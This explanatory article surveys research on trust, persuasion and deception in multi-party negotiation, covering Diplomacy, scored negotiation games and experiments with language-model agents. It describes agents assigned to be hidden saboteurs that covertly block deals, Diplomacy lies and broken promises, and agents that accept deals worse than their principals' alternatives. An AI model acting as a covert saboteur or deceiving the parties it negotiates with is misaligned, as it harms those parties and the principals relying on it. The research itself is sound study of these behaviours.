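# Trust, Persuasion and Deception in Negotiations Among Several Parties: What AI Research Has Found

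## Bargaining among three or more parties, and the games used to study it

In multi-party negotiation, three or more parties seek an agreement while some of their interests overlap and others conflict. The parties may be relatives settling the future of a family business, departments sharing a budget, or states. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *What Is Multiparty Negotiation?* cites a large example, the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which more than 170 countries agreed after seven years of talks to cut hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases.

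AI researchers have two reasons to study bargaining among several parties. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* that companies have begun to use AI systems in contract discussions and supplier negotiations. Such bargaining also requires abilities that chess and Go don't, because a party has to work with others whose goals only partly match its own and whose promises may be empty.

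### What a third party changes

Either party can end a two-party negotiation by walking out, but when one of three parties leaves, the other two can carry on. Two parties can also settle terms in private before the third finds out. They can sign a deal that excludes the third or, where a majority decides, pass one that the third must accept. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the excluded party's alternative to an agreement is often a deal among the others.

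Parties that coordinate in this way form a coalition. According to the same slides, coalitions often form one member at a time and depend on persuasion and trust, because each member has to worry that another will defect or leak what it has heard. Majorities can also be unstable, and this instability is central to the game So Long Sucker.

A third party also sees how the other two treat each other. A supplier that breaks a promise to one customer while another watches damages its reputation with both, so it may keep the promise mainly to preserve the other customer's trust. Private talks weaken this check because the supplier can promise the same goods to both customers without either finding out until delivery.

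A party's gain from a deal depends on what it would get without one. Negotiators call this its BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Suppose a baker, a florist and a grocer can each hire a delivery van for $100 a week, or share a larger one for $210. The baker's BATNA is to pay $100, so any share below that is a gain. If the other two have no better option, they might agree to pay as much as $100 each, and the baker's share could be as low as $10.

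Now the florist and the grocer find a van for two at $150 and plan to pay $75 each. Their BATNAs have improved, and together they will pay no more than $150 towards the larger van. The baker must therefore pay at least $60 to keep them in the three-way deal, although nothing about the baker's own business has changed. If they sign for the smaller van, the baker is back to paying $100. Lawrence Susskind and Robert Mnookin, whose analysis the Harvard Program on Negotiation follows, count these shifting BATNAs among the main difficulties of multi-party bargaining. The florist's $75 alternative also depends on the grocer keeping their agreement.

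### Binding agreements, non-binding agreements and cheap talk

An agreement is binding when something other than the parties' goodwill, such as a court or the rules of a game, prevents them from breaking it, and non-binding when they remain free to break it. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) define this distinction formally in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*. Let $A_i$ be the set of actions open to party $i$. A contract between $i$ and $j$ is a pair $(R_i, R_j)$, where $R_i \subseteq A_i$ and $R_j \subseteq A_j$ are the sets of actions the contract permits each party. Party $i$ must choose from $R_i$ if the contract is binding, but if it is non-binding, $i$ announces the same restriction and can still choose any action in $A_i$.

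Cheap talk consists of messages that bind no one and have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain that such messages can still have value because people act on what they hear, and a speaker may lose when a listener acts on a falsehood.

In their example, a company called Rayco must give an applicant, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco initially thinks both are equally likely. If her ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and 1 to Rayco. If it is low, the undemanding job is worth 1 to her and 3 to Rayco. A mismatch is worth nothing to either. Sally has no reason to lie, so she can tell Rayco her ability and Rayco can believe her.

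This breaks down if one payoff changes, so that the demanding job is worth 2 to Sally even when her ability is low, perhaps because it pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor her work. She then wants Rayco to believe her ability is high whether or not it is, so her claim to high ability carries no information. Rayco does best to ignore the claim and offer the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to Rayco on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one.

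In a case between these extremes, Sally wants to exaggerate her ability a little but would hate to get a job she cannot do. She can still credibly tell Rayco which broad band of ability she falls in, but not her exact level. The more her interests and Rayco's diverge, the broader the bands become.

Even when the parties' interests align, it is always possible for everyone to ignore what the others say and still play rationally. Farrell and Rabin find that outcome absurd among people who share a language, and they remark that real people seem to lie less, and doubt each other less, than game theory implies. In multi-party bargaining, the parties' interests can also move in and out of alignment. Two parties with a common rival have good reason to be truthful with each other about that rival, but that reason may vanish once the rival is beaten.

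### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy, which Allan B. Calhamer designed in the 1950s, consists largely of nonbinding talk about military plans. Seven players each run one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the map has 34 supply centers, provinces that each support one army or fleet. Russia starts with four and every other power with three, which leaves 12 unowned. A player who holds 18 centers wins, but the surviving players can agree to share a draw. Chance only determines which country each player gets.

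Each turn begins with a negotiation period, usually 15 minutes long. Players may talk privately in small groups, spread rumours, make threats, eavesdrop or put agreements in writing, but nothing they say or write is binding. Each player then secretly writes orders for their units, and everyone reveals their orders at the same time. Players therefore cannot see whether an ally has kept a promise before committing their own units.

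Players need allies because all units are equally strong. A unit attacking alone cannot dislodge another that holds its position. To win the province, the attacker needs support from a neighbouring unit, which gives up its own move to make the attack two against one. The supporting unit may belong to another player.

Suppose it is autumn, when players count their centers. Turkey has an army in Bulgaria and wants Rumania, where there is a Russian fleet. Austria has an army in Serbia, which borders both provinces, and promises to support the Turkish attack. ("Turkey" and "Austria" are shorthand for the people or AI agents playing those countries.) The table shows the orders and the outcome if Austria keeps the promise, and if it breaks the promise in either of two ways.

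| Unit | Austria keeps its promise | Austria stands still | Austria attacks Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish army in Bulgaria | Move to Rumania | Move to Rumania | Move to Rumania |
| Russian fleet in Rumania | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Austrian army in Serbia | Support the Turkish move | Hold | Move to Bulgaria |
| Austrian fleet in Greece | Hold | Hold | Support the move to Bulgaria |
| Outcome | Turkey takes Rumania, two against one | Nothing moves | Turkey fails in Rumania and loses Bulgaria, two against one |

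Austria's promise and Turkey's orders are the same in all three columns. If Austria keeps its word, Turkey gains a center and Russia loses one. If Austria stands still, Turkey wastes a turn. If Austria attacks, Turkey loses a center, having ordered the unit that could have guarded Bulgaria to leave it.

The result on the board can mislead players about whether an ally kept its promise. Suppose Austria's army in Serbia supports a Turkish advance, as promised. If a Russian army attacks Serbia from Budapest, it "cuts" that support even if the attack fails, and the Turkish advance stalls. Turkey can see from the orders, which are public by then, that Austria kept its promise, but it can't tell from them why Austria wrote what it wrote. The rules hold players to any legal order, including one written by mistake, so an error can look identical to a deliberate double-cross.

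Kramár and colleagues put the number of legal combinations of orders in a single turn of Diplomacy at between 10^21 and 10^64, whereas a chess player has fewer than 100 moves to consider. Because the game is so large, much AI research has used "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't exchange messages. In "full-press" Diplomacy, they talk freely.

### Scored negotiation games

Diplomacy has no price list: a player must judge for themselves what an ally's help is worth. Scored negotiation games supply the numbers. They descend from exercises that Susskind developed in the 1980s to teach negotiation, and Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, adapted them for AI agents. The parties must choose one option on each of several issues. Each has secret points for every option, and the value of a deal to party $i$ is the sum

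$$u_i(x) = \sum_k s_{i,k}(x_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the option chosen on issue $k$ and $s_{i,k}$ is the party's points for it. A party should accept only if the sum reaches its threshold, which normally equals its BATNA.

Here is a miniature version, with a company that wants to build a plant, a ministry that funds it, and the residents nearby.

| | Company | Ministry | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
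| Site: riverside | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Site: hillside | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Compensation: none | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Compensation: medium | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Compensation: high | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| BATNA | 55 | 50 | 35 |

Two sites and three levels of compensation make six possible deals.

| Deal | Company | Ministry | Residents | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside, none | 100 | 60 | 10 | Company, ministry |
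| Riverside, medium | 80 | 50 | 40 | All three |
| Riverside, high | 50 | 30 | 70 | Residents |
| Hillside, none | 80 | 100 | 40 | All three |
| Hillside, medium | 60 | 90 | 70 | All three |
| Hillside, high | 30 | 70 | 100 | Ministry, residents |

Three deals are acceptable to every party. The riverside site with medium compensation is a poor choice, because the hillside site with no compensation is worth 50 points more to the ministry and the same to the others. Parties who cannot see each other's points might still settle for the riverside deal. The main disagreement is over compensation at the hillside site, where the company prefers none and the residents prefer a medium sum.

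If two votes out of three are enough, the company and the ministry can pass the riverside site with no compensation. That leaves the residents with 10 points, when no deal at all would have given them 35. The residents can respond by offering the ministry the hillside site with high compensation, which is worth 70 points to the ministry, compared with 60 for the riverside deal. The company and the residents are then competing for the ministry's vote, and each can use claims about its own limits to bargain.

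The game of Abdelnabi and colleagues is larger, with six parties, five issues and 720 possible deals, of which about 55 can pass. To pass, a deal must satisfy at least five parties, including the one proposing the project and the one providing the budget. After 24 rounds of talks, the project's proposer names a final deal. One variant makes a party a saboteur by setting its BATNA above 100, the highest score any deal can give, so that it always prefers the talks to fail. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) keeps the same private points and thresholds, and its agents try to infer the others' preferences from past offers and remarks.

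Sarker and colleagues changed the voting and, more importantly, made the same parties negotiate again on a new project. Five parties negotiate over five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. The parties vote after every proposal, and the game ends when a deal gets four of the five votes, counting the proposer's own. One party secretly wants no agreement, and because points are private, the others cannot be sure whether a refusal is sabotage or hard bargaining.

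These games are less objective than their numerical scoring makes them look. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, re-ran the 2023 game and found that its text required a deal to exceed a party's threshold, while its code also accepted a deal that equalled it. In the miniature game, that difference decides whether the ministry accepts the riverside site with medium compensation. The code also lowered the proposing party's threshold by 10 points, which makes success easier. After correcting such problems, they still found that models performed inconsistently from one game to the next, and concluded that the benchmark does not support an objective ranking of models.

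A high rate of agreement can also be a bad sign, because an agent that accepts every offer closes many deals but serves its principal badly. In the baseline games of Sarker and colleagues, agents running on GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning off reached a deal 99.5% of the time, but the rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than its BATNA, was 67.8%. With reasoning on, the agreement rate was 95.5% and the rate of invalid agreements was 14.7%.

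### Language-model agents and value functions

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. It becomes an agent when other software gives it a description of a situation, carries out part of its output as an action, and gives it the result. In the 2023 scored game, each agent's input contains the shared story, its own secret points and threshold, the rules, and the most recent public remarks. The agent first writes in a private scratchpad, where it can add up points and guess what the others want. It then writes a public answer, which is the only part the other parties see, and usually a private plan, which the software adds to the agent's input on its next turn.

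Diplomacy needs more translation before language models can play it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) turns the board into text that lists nearby enemies, reachable supply centers and every legal move. Each model also keeps a private diary and a label for every other power, from "Enemy" to "Ally". The models, none of which had special training in the game, exchange private or public messages and then submit orders. If a model takes longer than 30 seconds or garbles its answer, the software retries and eventually substitutes an order to hold. The game engine also rejected between 6% and 14% of submitted orders. This complicates the study of promises, because a promised support can fail to appear due to a formatting error.

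Other Diplomacy programs negotiate without sentences. The agents of Kramár and colleagues exchange contracts through a fixed protocol and rely on a value function, which has learned to estimate each player's chance of winning from the board position. Suppose, with invented figures, that Austria promises to support Turkey, whose chance of winning is 14% now, 18% if Austria keeps its promise and 9% if Austria attacks instead. Keeping the promise adds four points to Turkey's chances, while an attack leaves them nine points lower than honest support would. To decide whether to sign a contract, an agent can simulate the next turn many times with the contract in force and many times without it, then compare the estimates. However, the researchers took their value function from agents trained on no-press Diplomacy, so its estimates reflect play among opponents who never talk.

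### Why researchers use games

In an ordinary negotiation, it is often hard to tell whether someone kept a promise. The promise may have been oral, the action may happen months later out of sight, and the parties may disagree about what they agreed. A game records both the promise and the later action, and it allows only a small set of actions. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) makes this case for Diplomacy, which it uses to study Cicero, an AI system from Meta that plays the game with people in English. When England tells Germany that it will support a move into Sweden, the orders at the end of the turn show whether it did.

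The matching takes some interpretation, because players seldom phrase their messages as orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues annotated 8,878 utterances from human games. Roughly half, 4,412, contained no intended move, and only 598 specified one in full. The rest left out details such as the type of unit, its location or what exactly a player was agreeing to, which a reader had to infer from the state of the board. The clearest promises are therefore the easiest to check, and the matching may miss a vague assurance that misleads an ally.

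Games can also be used to record what a player intended before speaking. The same researchers asked the human players to enter their planned moves before any discussion and to mark which of their own messages were lies. For language-model agents, the scratchpad or diary provides a similar private record.

Once researchers have a list of known lies, they can test how well a person or a program finds them, and they usually report precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are lies. Recall is the share of all lies that get flagged. If players send 1,000 messages, 50 of them lies, and a detector flags 40, of which 30 are lies, its precision is 75% (30 of 40) and its recall is 60% (30 of 50). Flagging every message would raise recall to 100% but cut precision to 5%. A detector that flags nothing would classify 950 of the 1,000 messages correctly but catch no lies.

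## Trust: expecting another party to keep its word, and acting on it

A party trusts another when it expects the other to act as agreed and is confident enough to rely on that at some risk. In the Diplomacy example, Turkey relies on Austria when it orders its army out of Bulgaria, because Turkey would then lose the province if Austria attacked. A Turkish player who believed Austria but kept the army in Bulgaria would not be relying on Austria's promise.

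How strong the expectation must be depends on the stakes. Suppose again that Turkey's chance of winning is 18% if Austria keeps its promise and 9% if Austria attacks, and that keeping the army at home leaves it at 14%. If Turkey thinks Austria will keep its word with probability $p$, moving out gives Turkey a winning chance, in percent, of

$$18p + 9(1-p)$$

which exceeds 14 once $p$ is above 5/9, or about 56%. If an attack would cut Turkey's chance to 2% rather than 9%, $p$ would have to exceed 75%. The same opinion of Austria can therefore justify relying on it for one move and not for another.

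According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, someone who trusts must accept being vulnerable to the other party and rely on that party to be both competent and willing. Competence matters in Diplomacy because an ally can fail Turkey by miswriting an order as well as by changing sides. Trust is also usually limited to particular actions. Turkey might trust Austria to support an attack on Rumania but not to keep the plan from Russia. The more closely one party monitors or constrains another, the less it needs to trust. Binding contracts and penalties for breaking promises can make good conduct more likely, but partly by leaving the other party less freedom to behave badly.

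Reliability, reputation, liking and cooperation resemble trust, but each can occur without it. A supplier may be reliable, nearly always delivering on time, before a particular buyer depends on it. Its reputation is what other customers report, and a buyer who has read those reports can still order elsewhere. Someone can like a friend but never be willing to lend them money. Parties can also cooperate without trust, as when two traders exchange goods for cash on the spot, or two Diplomacy players leave a border alone because neither has a unit to spare.

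Defining trust as expectation plus reliance is close to what philosophers call risk-assessment views, which hold that we trust people when we rely on them because the risk seems low. Critics object that these views don't separate trust from mere reliance, such as relying on an alarm clock. Annette Baier argued that people we trust can betray us, and not just disappoint us as a broken clock would, because we rely on their goodwill. But people also trust strangers without assuming goodwill. Russell Hardin argued instead that trustworthy people take our interests into account out of self-interest, because they want the relationship to continue. His account describes many Diplomacy alliances fairly well while the allies still need each other.

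The economic games that researchers most often use to measure trust leave motives aside. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) describes trust in such games as voluntary exposure to risk, based on beliefs about the other player.

### Does sending money show trust?

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, introduced the best known of these games, the investment game. Two strangers in separate rooms each get $10. The first can send any part of it to the second, and the experimenter triples whatever the first player sends. The second player then decides how much to send back. If the first sends $s$ and the second returns $r$, they finish with

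$$10 - s + r \quad \text{and} \quad 10 + 3s - r$$

respectively. A second player who cares only about money returns nothing, and a first player who foresees this sends nothing, so both go home with $10. If the first player had sent everything, they would have had $40 between them. Sending money pays only if the second player returns more than a third of the tripled sum.

Each pair played only once and stayed anonymous, even to the experimenters, which ruled out reputation, contracts and threats of punishment as reasons to send money. Even so, 30 of the 32 first players sent something, and the average was $5.16. According to EconPort's summary of the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 28 second players had a partner who sent more than $1. Of these, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. On average, the senders lost 50 cents.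 When a new group read about these results before playing, senders gained $1.10 on average, although they sent only slightly more. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) cites a survey of such experiments that puts the typical return to trusting at around zero, which makes sending money a poor choice purely as an investment.

People who send money may instead be generous. In *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, Cox (2004) tested this by letting some first players send money to people who could not return any. Of 30 such players, 19 still sent something. The 30 players sent an average of $3.63, compared with $5.97 in a separate group who played the ordinary game. Cox counts an action as trusting only if the player sends more than they would if they knew nothing would come back. By that standard, trust explains the $2.34 difference, or about two-fifths of what people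 sent in the ordinary game. Because different people played the two versions, the comparison cannot show which senders trusted their partners.

Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, found the same pattern among senders in an online experiment in the United States, but could not reproduce Cox's other main finding, that second players return money partly to repay a kindness. Cox's subtraction also assumes that people see the two versions as the same game except for the possibility of a return. Detemple's (2024) *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game* gives some reason to doubt this, because people perceived the same game quite differently and the order in which they played the games changed their perceptions.

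People may also send money because they are willing to take a risk, rather than because they trust the recipient. *Distinguishing trust from risk* (Houser, Schunk and Winter, 2010) compared investments when a person decided the return with investments when a computer did. People's attitudes to risk predicted how much they invested when the computer decided, but not when a person did.

In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2003) asked people how likely a good outcome would have to be before they would give up a sure payoff for it. People demanded better odds when another person would decide the outcome than when chance would. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) found the same tendency across six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman. They attributed it to betrayal aversion, which means that losing through another person's choice feels worse than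 losing the same amount through bad luck. In the game Diplomacy, for example, a player controlling Turkey who would accept a 56% chance of success on a roll of the dice may want better odds when success depends on Austria keeping its word.

*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) reviews work in which Xie and colleagues had language models play the investment game as 53 invented human personas and concluded that the models generally showed trust. But *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) repeats Cox's caution that senders in these games may be altruistic rather than trusting.

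*Social Priors* (2026) comes closer to measuring expectation because its researchers separately asked each model how much it expected back if it sent all $10. They also compared "prosocial" and "antisocial" versions of a trained model. Given a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had reciprocated, the antisocial version sent $7.30 to an unspecified person but only $3.70 to a user of an AI assistant. The prosocial version sent about $8.60 to each. In another test, where a device controlled the return but any money left over still went to the other participant, both versions sent about $9. So the antisocial version's behavior depended on who or what controlled the return, not simply on a lower willingness to part with money.

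After three exchanges in which the other player had exploited the sender, both versions sent nothing, but after ten such exchanges the prosocial version sent $4.30. This is harder to explain, because more evidence of bad faith should not make anyone expect good faith. The amount a model sends is therefore an unreliable measure of what it expects.

### Two ways to keep a trust score

A party that meets the same counterparts repeatedly can base its expectations on their record. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a method for online marketplaces that counts good and bad experiences. Suppose a party has behaved well $r$ times and badly $s$ times. Suppose also that, before any of this, every probability of good behavior between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely, an assumption known as a uniform prior. Updating on the record then gives a Beta distribution, a curve showing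 how plausible each probability now is, with parameters $r+1$ and $s+1$. The trust score is the mean of that distribution:

$$\tau = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

With no record, the score is 1/2. A single good experience raises it to 2/3 rather than to certainty. After seven good experiences and one bad one, it is 8/10.

Because parties can change, the method includes a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old counts when new evidence arrives. Sarker and colleagues set it at 0.9 when they adapted the method to repeated negotiations. After each game, a language model counts each counterpart's good and bad acts. Keeping a commitment is a good act, while demanding an option and then rejecting it once someone offers it is a bad one. The software converts the two counts into shares of their total, so a game that produces any evidence adds one unit overall. Here are three invented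 games with the same counterpart.

| Game | Good acts | Bad acts | Good evidence so far | Bad evidence so far | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 / 3 = 0.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.75 + 1 = 1.675 | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 | 2.675 / 3.9 = 0.69 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.9 × 1.675 = 1.5075 | 0.9 × 0.225 + 1 = 1.2025 | 2.5075 / 4.71 = 0.53 |

A moving average is simpler. The agent gives its counterpart a mark between 0 and 1 for the latest game and blends it with the old score. If the old score gets a weight of 0.7, a counterpart that starts at 0.5 and earns a mark of 0.2 ends up at

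$$0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.41$$

A second mark of 0.2 would take it down to about 0.35, and further ones would bring it steadily closer to 0.2.

A lapse after a long good record lowers the moving average more than the beta score. After ten spotless games, the beta score in Sarker and colleagues' version is 0.88 and the moving average is 0.99. One thoroughly bad game then lowers the beta score to 0.77 and the moving average to 0.69. The latest game always makes up 30% of the moving average, but it counts for less in the beta score as evidence accumulates.

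Both scores can mislead if a party behaves well when little is at stake. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other favorably. A Diplomacy player could likewise keep ten small promises to build trust before breaking a large one. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback from valuable transactions, but this does little to expose a party that has not yet been seriously tempted.

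### Twenty games with a hidden saboteur

Sarker and colleagues used both kinds of score to test whether language-model agents can learn whom to trust, and whether they negotiate better as a result. In their game, five parties negotiate a deal that needs four votes to pass, and one of the five is a hidden saboteur. The same parties play 20 games in a row. Each game allows up to 15 proposals and has 1,024 possible deals, of which seven to ten would satisfy all four honest parties.

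Under this voting rule, a proposal can pass with one rejection. If the saboteur votes no, all four honest parties have to support the deal, so any one of them can block it by holding out for better terms. Some were likely to hold out because the researchers told them to be hard bargainers. These agents reject deals that barely beat their BATNA until they have good evidence that the others will not offer more. One set of games had two hard bargainers and two more accommodating honest parties, and another had one hard bargainer and three accommodating parties.

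Agents carry nothing from one game to the next except their trust scores, which start at 0.5. The researchers compared three ways of updating them:

- In the beta reputation system, the model counts good and bad acts and the software computes the score.
- With a rubric, the model calculates five statistics about each party, such as how often its rejection was decisive and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. It then chooses how to weight them.
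- In free-form assessment, the model picks its own criteria.

The rubric and free-form methods both feed their marks into a moving average with the weights in the example above.

The researchers also varied what they told agents about the scores. In the scores-only version, agents saw the numbers and a definition of trust. In the guided version, the researchers also explained how to use the scores. They advised voters that a tolerable deal backed by trusted parties was probably close to the best they would get, and they advised proposers to stop trying to win over a party that always blocked and to satisfy everyone else. Each condition had ten runs of 20 games.

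The main results come from Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast, both with reasoning on. An agent counted as detecting the saboteur if it trusted that party less than every other counterpart, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. In the games with two hard bargainers, agents detected the saboteur in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. Gemini did best with free-form assessment, at about 98%, and worst with the rubric, at 74–77%. Grok did best with the rubric, at 95.5–97.4%, and worst with free-form assessment, at 75–89%. The beta system came second for both models, at 89.5–95.4%.

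Some of the mistakes came from confusing a tough negotiator with a saboteur. When Gemini agents using the rubric voted on a proposal from a party they distrusted, that party was the saboteur only 27–30% of the time, and was usually an honest hard bargainer. Grok's hard bargainers made a different mistake under guided free-form assessment, giving the saboteur an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from the accommodating agents. Their private notes suggest they did so because they often took constant rejection as a sign of predictability and reliability, even though others can't rely on a party that predictably says no to help reach a deal.

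The table shows how often the games ended in agreement, in percent.

| Condition | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, two | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Beta, scores only | 53.0 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 |
| Beta, guided | 50.5 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 68.5 |
| Rubric, scores only | 48.5 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 37.0 |
| Rubric, guided | 45.0 | 42.5 | 52.0 | 58.0 |
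| Free-form, scores only | 47.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| Free-form, guided | 47.0 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 |
| All scores fixed at 0.5, guided | 41.5 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 49.0 |
| Random scores, guided | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 | 55.5 |

Scores alone never produced a statistically significant increase in agreement. With guidance, the agreement rate for Grok's agents rose under every method, by 9 to 23 points. Gemini's largest increase was 16 points. In the two Grok conditions with a 23-point increase, the honest parties' average gain over their BATNAs also rose by 43–45%.

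The last two rows test whether the guidance alone made agents more agreeable. When every score stayed at 0.5, agreement fell below the level without trust scores in three of the four cases. Random scores made no significant difference compared with having no scores, although Grok's agreement rate with one hard bargainer rose by 10 points. In that setting, real free-form scores raised the rate by another 13 points, a significant improvement over random scores. The information in the scores clearly helped, but ten runs are too few to rule out that the guidance also had some effect of its own there.

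### The trust-agreement gap

Guidance could have helped agents form more accurate scores or make better use of the scores they had. To separate these effects, Sarker and colleagues ran a replay test with Grok, in which they gave agents with guidance the scores that agents without guidance had formed. These are the agreement rates, in percent, with one hard bargainer.

| Method | Scores only | Same scores, with guidance | Guidance throughout |
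|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 35.5 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Rubric | 37.0 | 65.0 | 58.0 |
| Free-form | 45.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 |

On average, guidance added 25.0 points when the scores stayed the same and 25.8 points when agents also formed new scores under guidance. So nearly all of the improvement came from agents using the scores better. With two hard bargainers, the replay gains were only 3.5 to 8 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

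The trust-agreement gap is the amount of agreement that a model loses by failing to make the best use of its trust scores. Let $\alpha(I)$ be the probability of agreement when agents follow instruction $I$ about using a given set of scores. If $I_0$ is their current instruction, which may be no instruction at all, the gap is

$$\Delta = \sup_{I} \alpha(I) - \alpha(I_0)$$

where "sup" stands for the least upper bound, in effect the best rate that any instruction could achieve. The model and the scores stay the same throughout, so the gap measures only how well the model uses what it has learned about the others.

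The experiment gives only a lower bound on the gap, because nobody can test every possible instruction. With the beta scores, the guided prompt raised the share of games ending in a deal from 35.5% to 66.0%. The best possible instruction must do at least as well, so the gap is at least 30.5 points, give or take a sampling error of about 7 points. Since 64.5% of the scores-only games ended without a deal, guidance avoided 47% (30.5/64.5) of those failures, and a better prompt might avoid more. If a prompt doesn't help, that doesn't prove the gap is zero, because another prompt might.

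In games with two hard bargainers and trust scores, around 90% of Gemini's failures and up to 48% of Grok's were near misses. In these cases, an honest party proposed a deal that would have satisfied every honest party, but one hard bargainer voted against it along with the saboteur. That hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognized in its private reasoning only 0.8% of the time that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive.

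With guidance, proposers planned around this problem more often. They designed 41–52% of proposals to pass without the distrusted party's vote, compared with 0–13% without trust scores.

Gemini's agents could identify the saboteur very accurately but often didn't act on this knowledge, while Grok's agents made better use of their trust scores. When a Gemini hard bargainer cast the deciding vote against a deal, it ignored or overrode its trust score in 74–94% of cases, compared with 10–16% for Grok. Adding guidance changed Gemini's agreement rate by no more than 4 percentage points. Grok was harder to catch as the saboteur. When the researchers mixed the models, honest agents detected a Grok saboteur in 89–96% of assessments and a Gemini saboteur in 97–99%.

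The researchers left four other model configurations out of the main analysis. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, both with reasoning on, reached deals in about 95% of games even without trust scores, so they had little room to improve. The other two, Grok and GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning off, too often accepted deals below their BATNAs.

That is a reasonable way to choose models for measuring an effect, but it limits how widely the result applies. DeepSeek's agents faced the same saboteur, had the same hard-bargaining instructions and almost never accepted a deal below their BATNAs. They overcame the saboteur without any record of past conduct. Explicit trust scores seem to help mainly when agents would otherwise reach deadlock, which stronger models may do less often.

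### Is a number in a prompt trust?

A trust score is only text, so an agent that reads "0.31" next to another party's name might repeat the number without relying on that party or expecting anything of it.

Sarker and colleagues' voting data provide a partial answer. Their analysis covered only offers that met the voter's BATNA, so a rejection meant holding out for more rather than avoiding a loss. Agents accepted these offers an average of 9 to 40 points more often, depending on the condition, from proposers with scores above 0.55 than from those with scores below 0.45. For Grok, guidance widened this difference under every method.

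This comparison doesn't prove that the scores caused the votes. The distrusted proposer was usually the saboteur, whose offers may have been less attractive, and voters could also see how it had behaved earlier in the same game. The controls do show that the scores affected what agents did. With the same guidance, Grok's agents reached agreement 12.5 to 17 percentage points more often using replayed scores than when every score was 0.5, for all three methods in both settings.

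The agents' private reasoning supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence. Without trust scores, agents discussed the proposer's credibility in about 2% of votes. When trust scores were added, this rose to 91–99% for Grok and 20–63% for Gemini, but the prompt had just given the agents the proposer's score, which was an obvious cue to mention it. *The AI in the Mirror* also cautions that a model's written reasoning is not a reliable explanation of its behavior.

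The scores therefore act as expectations that influence decisions, but the agents take little of the risk that trust normally involves. The first deal to pass is final and every party receives its points, so nobody can break the agreement afterwards. A voter who trusts the wrong proposer may settle too early and miss a better deal, but it still gets what it voted for. Trust in this game is mostly about whether others are truthful about their limits. In Diplomacy, when Turkey moves its army out of Bulgaria, it also has to trust Austria to keep its promise, and it may lose the province if Austria does not. Agents that use trust scores would face that risk in games with repeated promises, where others can break their word after the agents have acted on it.

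## Persuasion: changing what another party does

Persuasion means using communication to get another party to do something it was not already going to do. In the Diplomacy example, Turkey moves its army out of Bulgaria after Austria promises to support it. Turkey is relying on Austria, but Austria may not have persuaded Turkey to move, because Turkey may have planned the move all along. To measure persuasion, researchers need to know what the listener planned before the talks.

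Wongkamjan and colleagues built a test for Diplomacy on this idea. Let $P_j$ be the orders that player $j$ plans before anyone speaks, $F_j$ the orders that $j$ finally submits, and $a$ an order that player $i$ suggests to $j$. Player $i$ has persuaded $j$ if

$$a \notin P_j \quad \text{and} \quad a \in F_j$$

Suppose Germany plans to send a fleet to the North Sea. England suggests Sweden instead and offers to support the move. If Germany's final orders send the fleet to Sweden, England has persuaded Germany.

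### Hard cases

The test is simple enough for a computer to apply to thousands of messages, but it sometimes gives a questionable answer.

| Case | Germany's plan | Message to Germany | Germany's final order | Persuasion, by the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | North Sea | England suggests Sweden | Sweden, for Germany's own reasons | Yes |
| Not acting | North Sea | England asks Germany to stay out of the North Sea | Hold | No |
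| Confirming a plan | Sweden | England recommends Sweden | Sweden | No |
| Threat | North Sea | England will attack Denmark unless Germany goes to Sweden | Sweden | Yes |
| Bribe | North Sea | England offers Belgium if Germany goes to Sweden | Sweden | Yes |
| Third-party advice | North Sea | France, which gains nothing either way, suggests Sweden | Sweden | Yes, by France |

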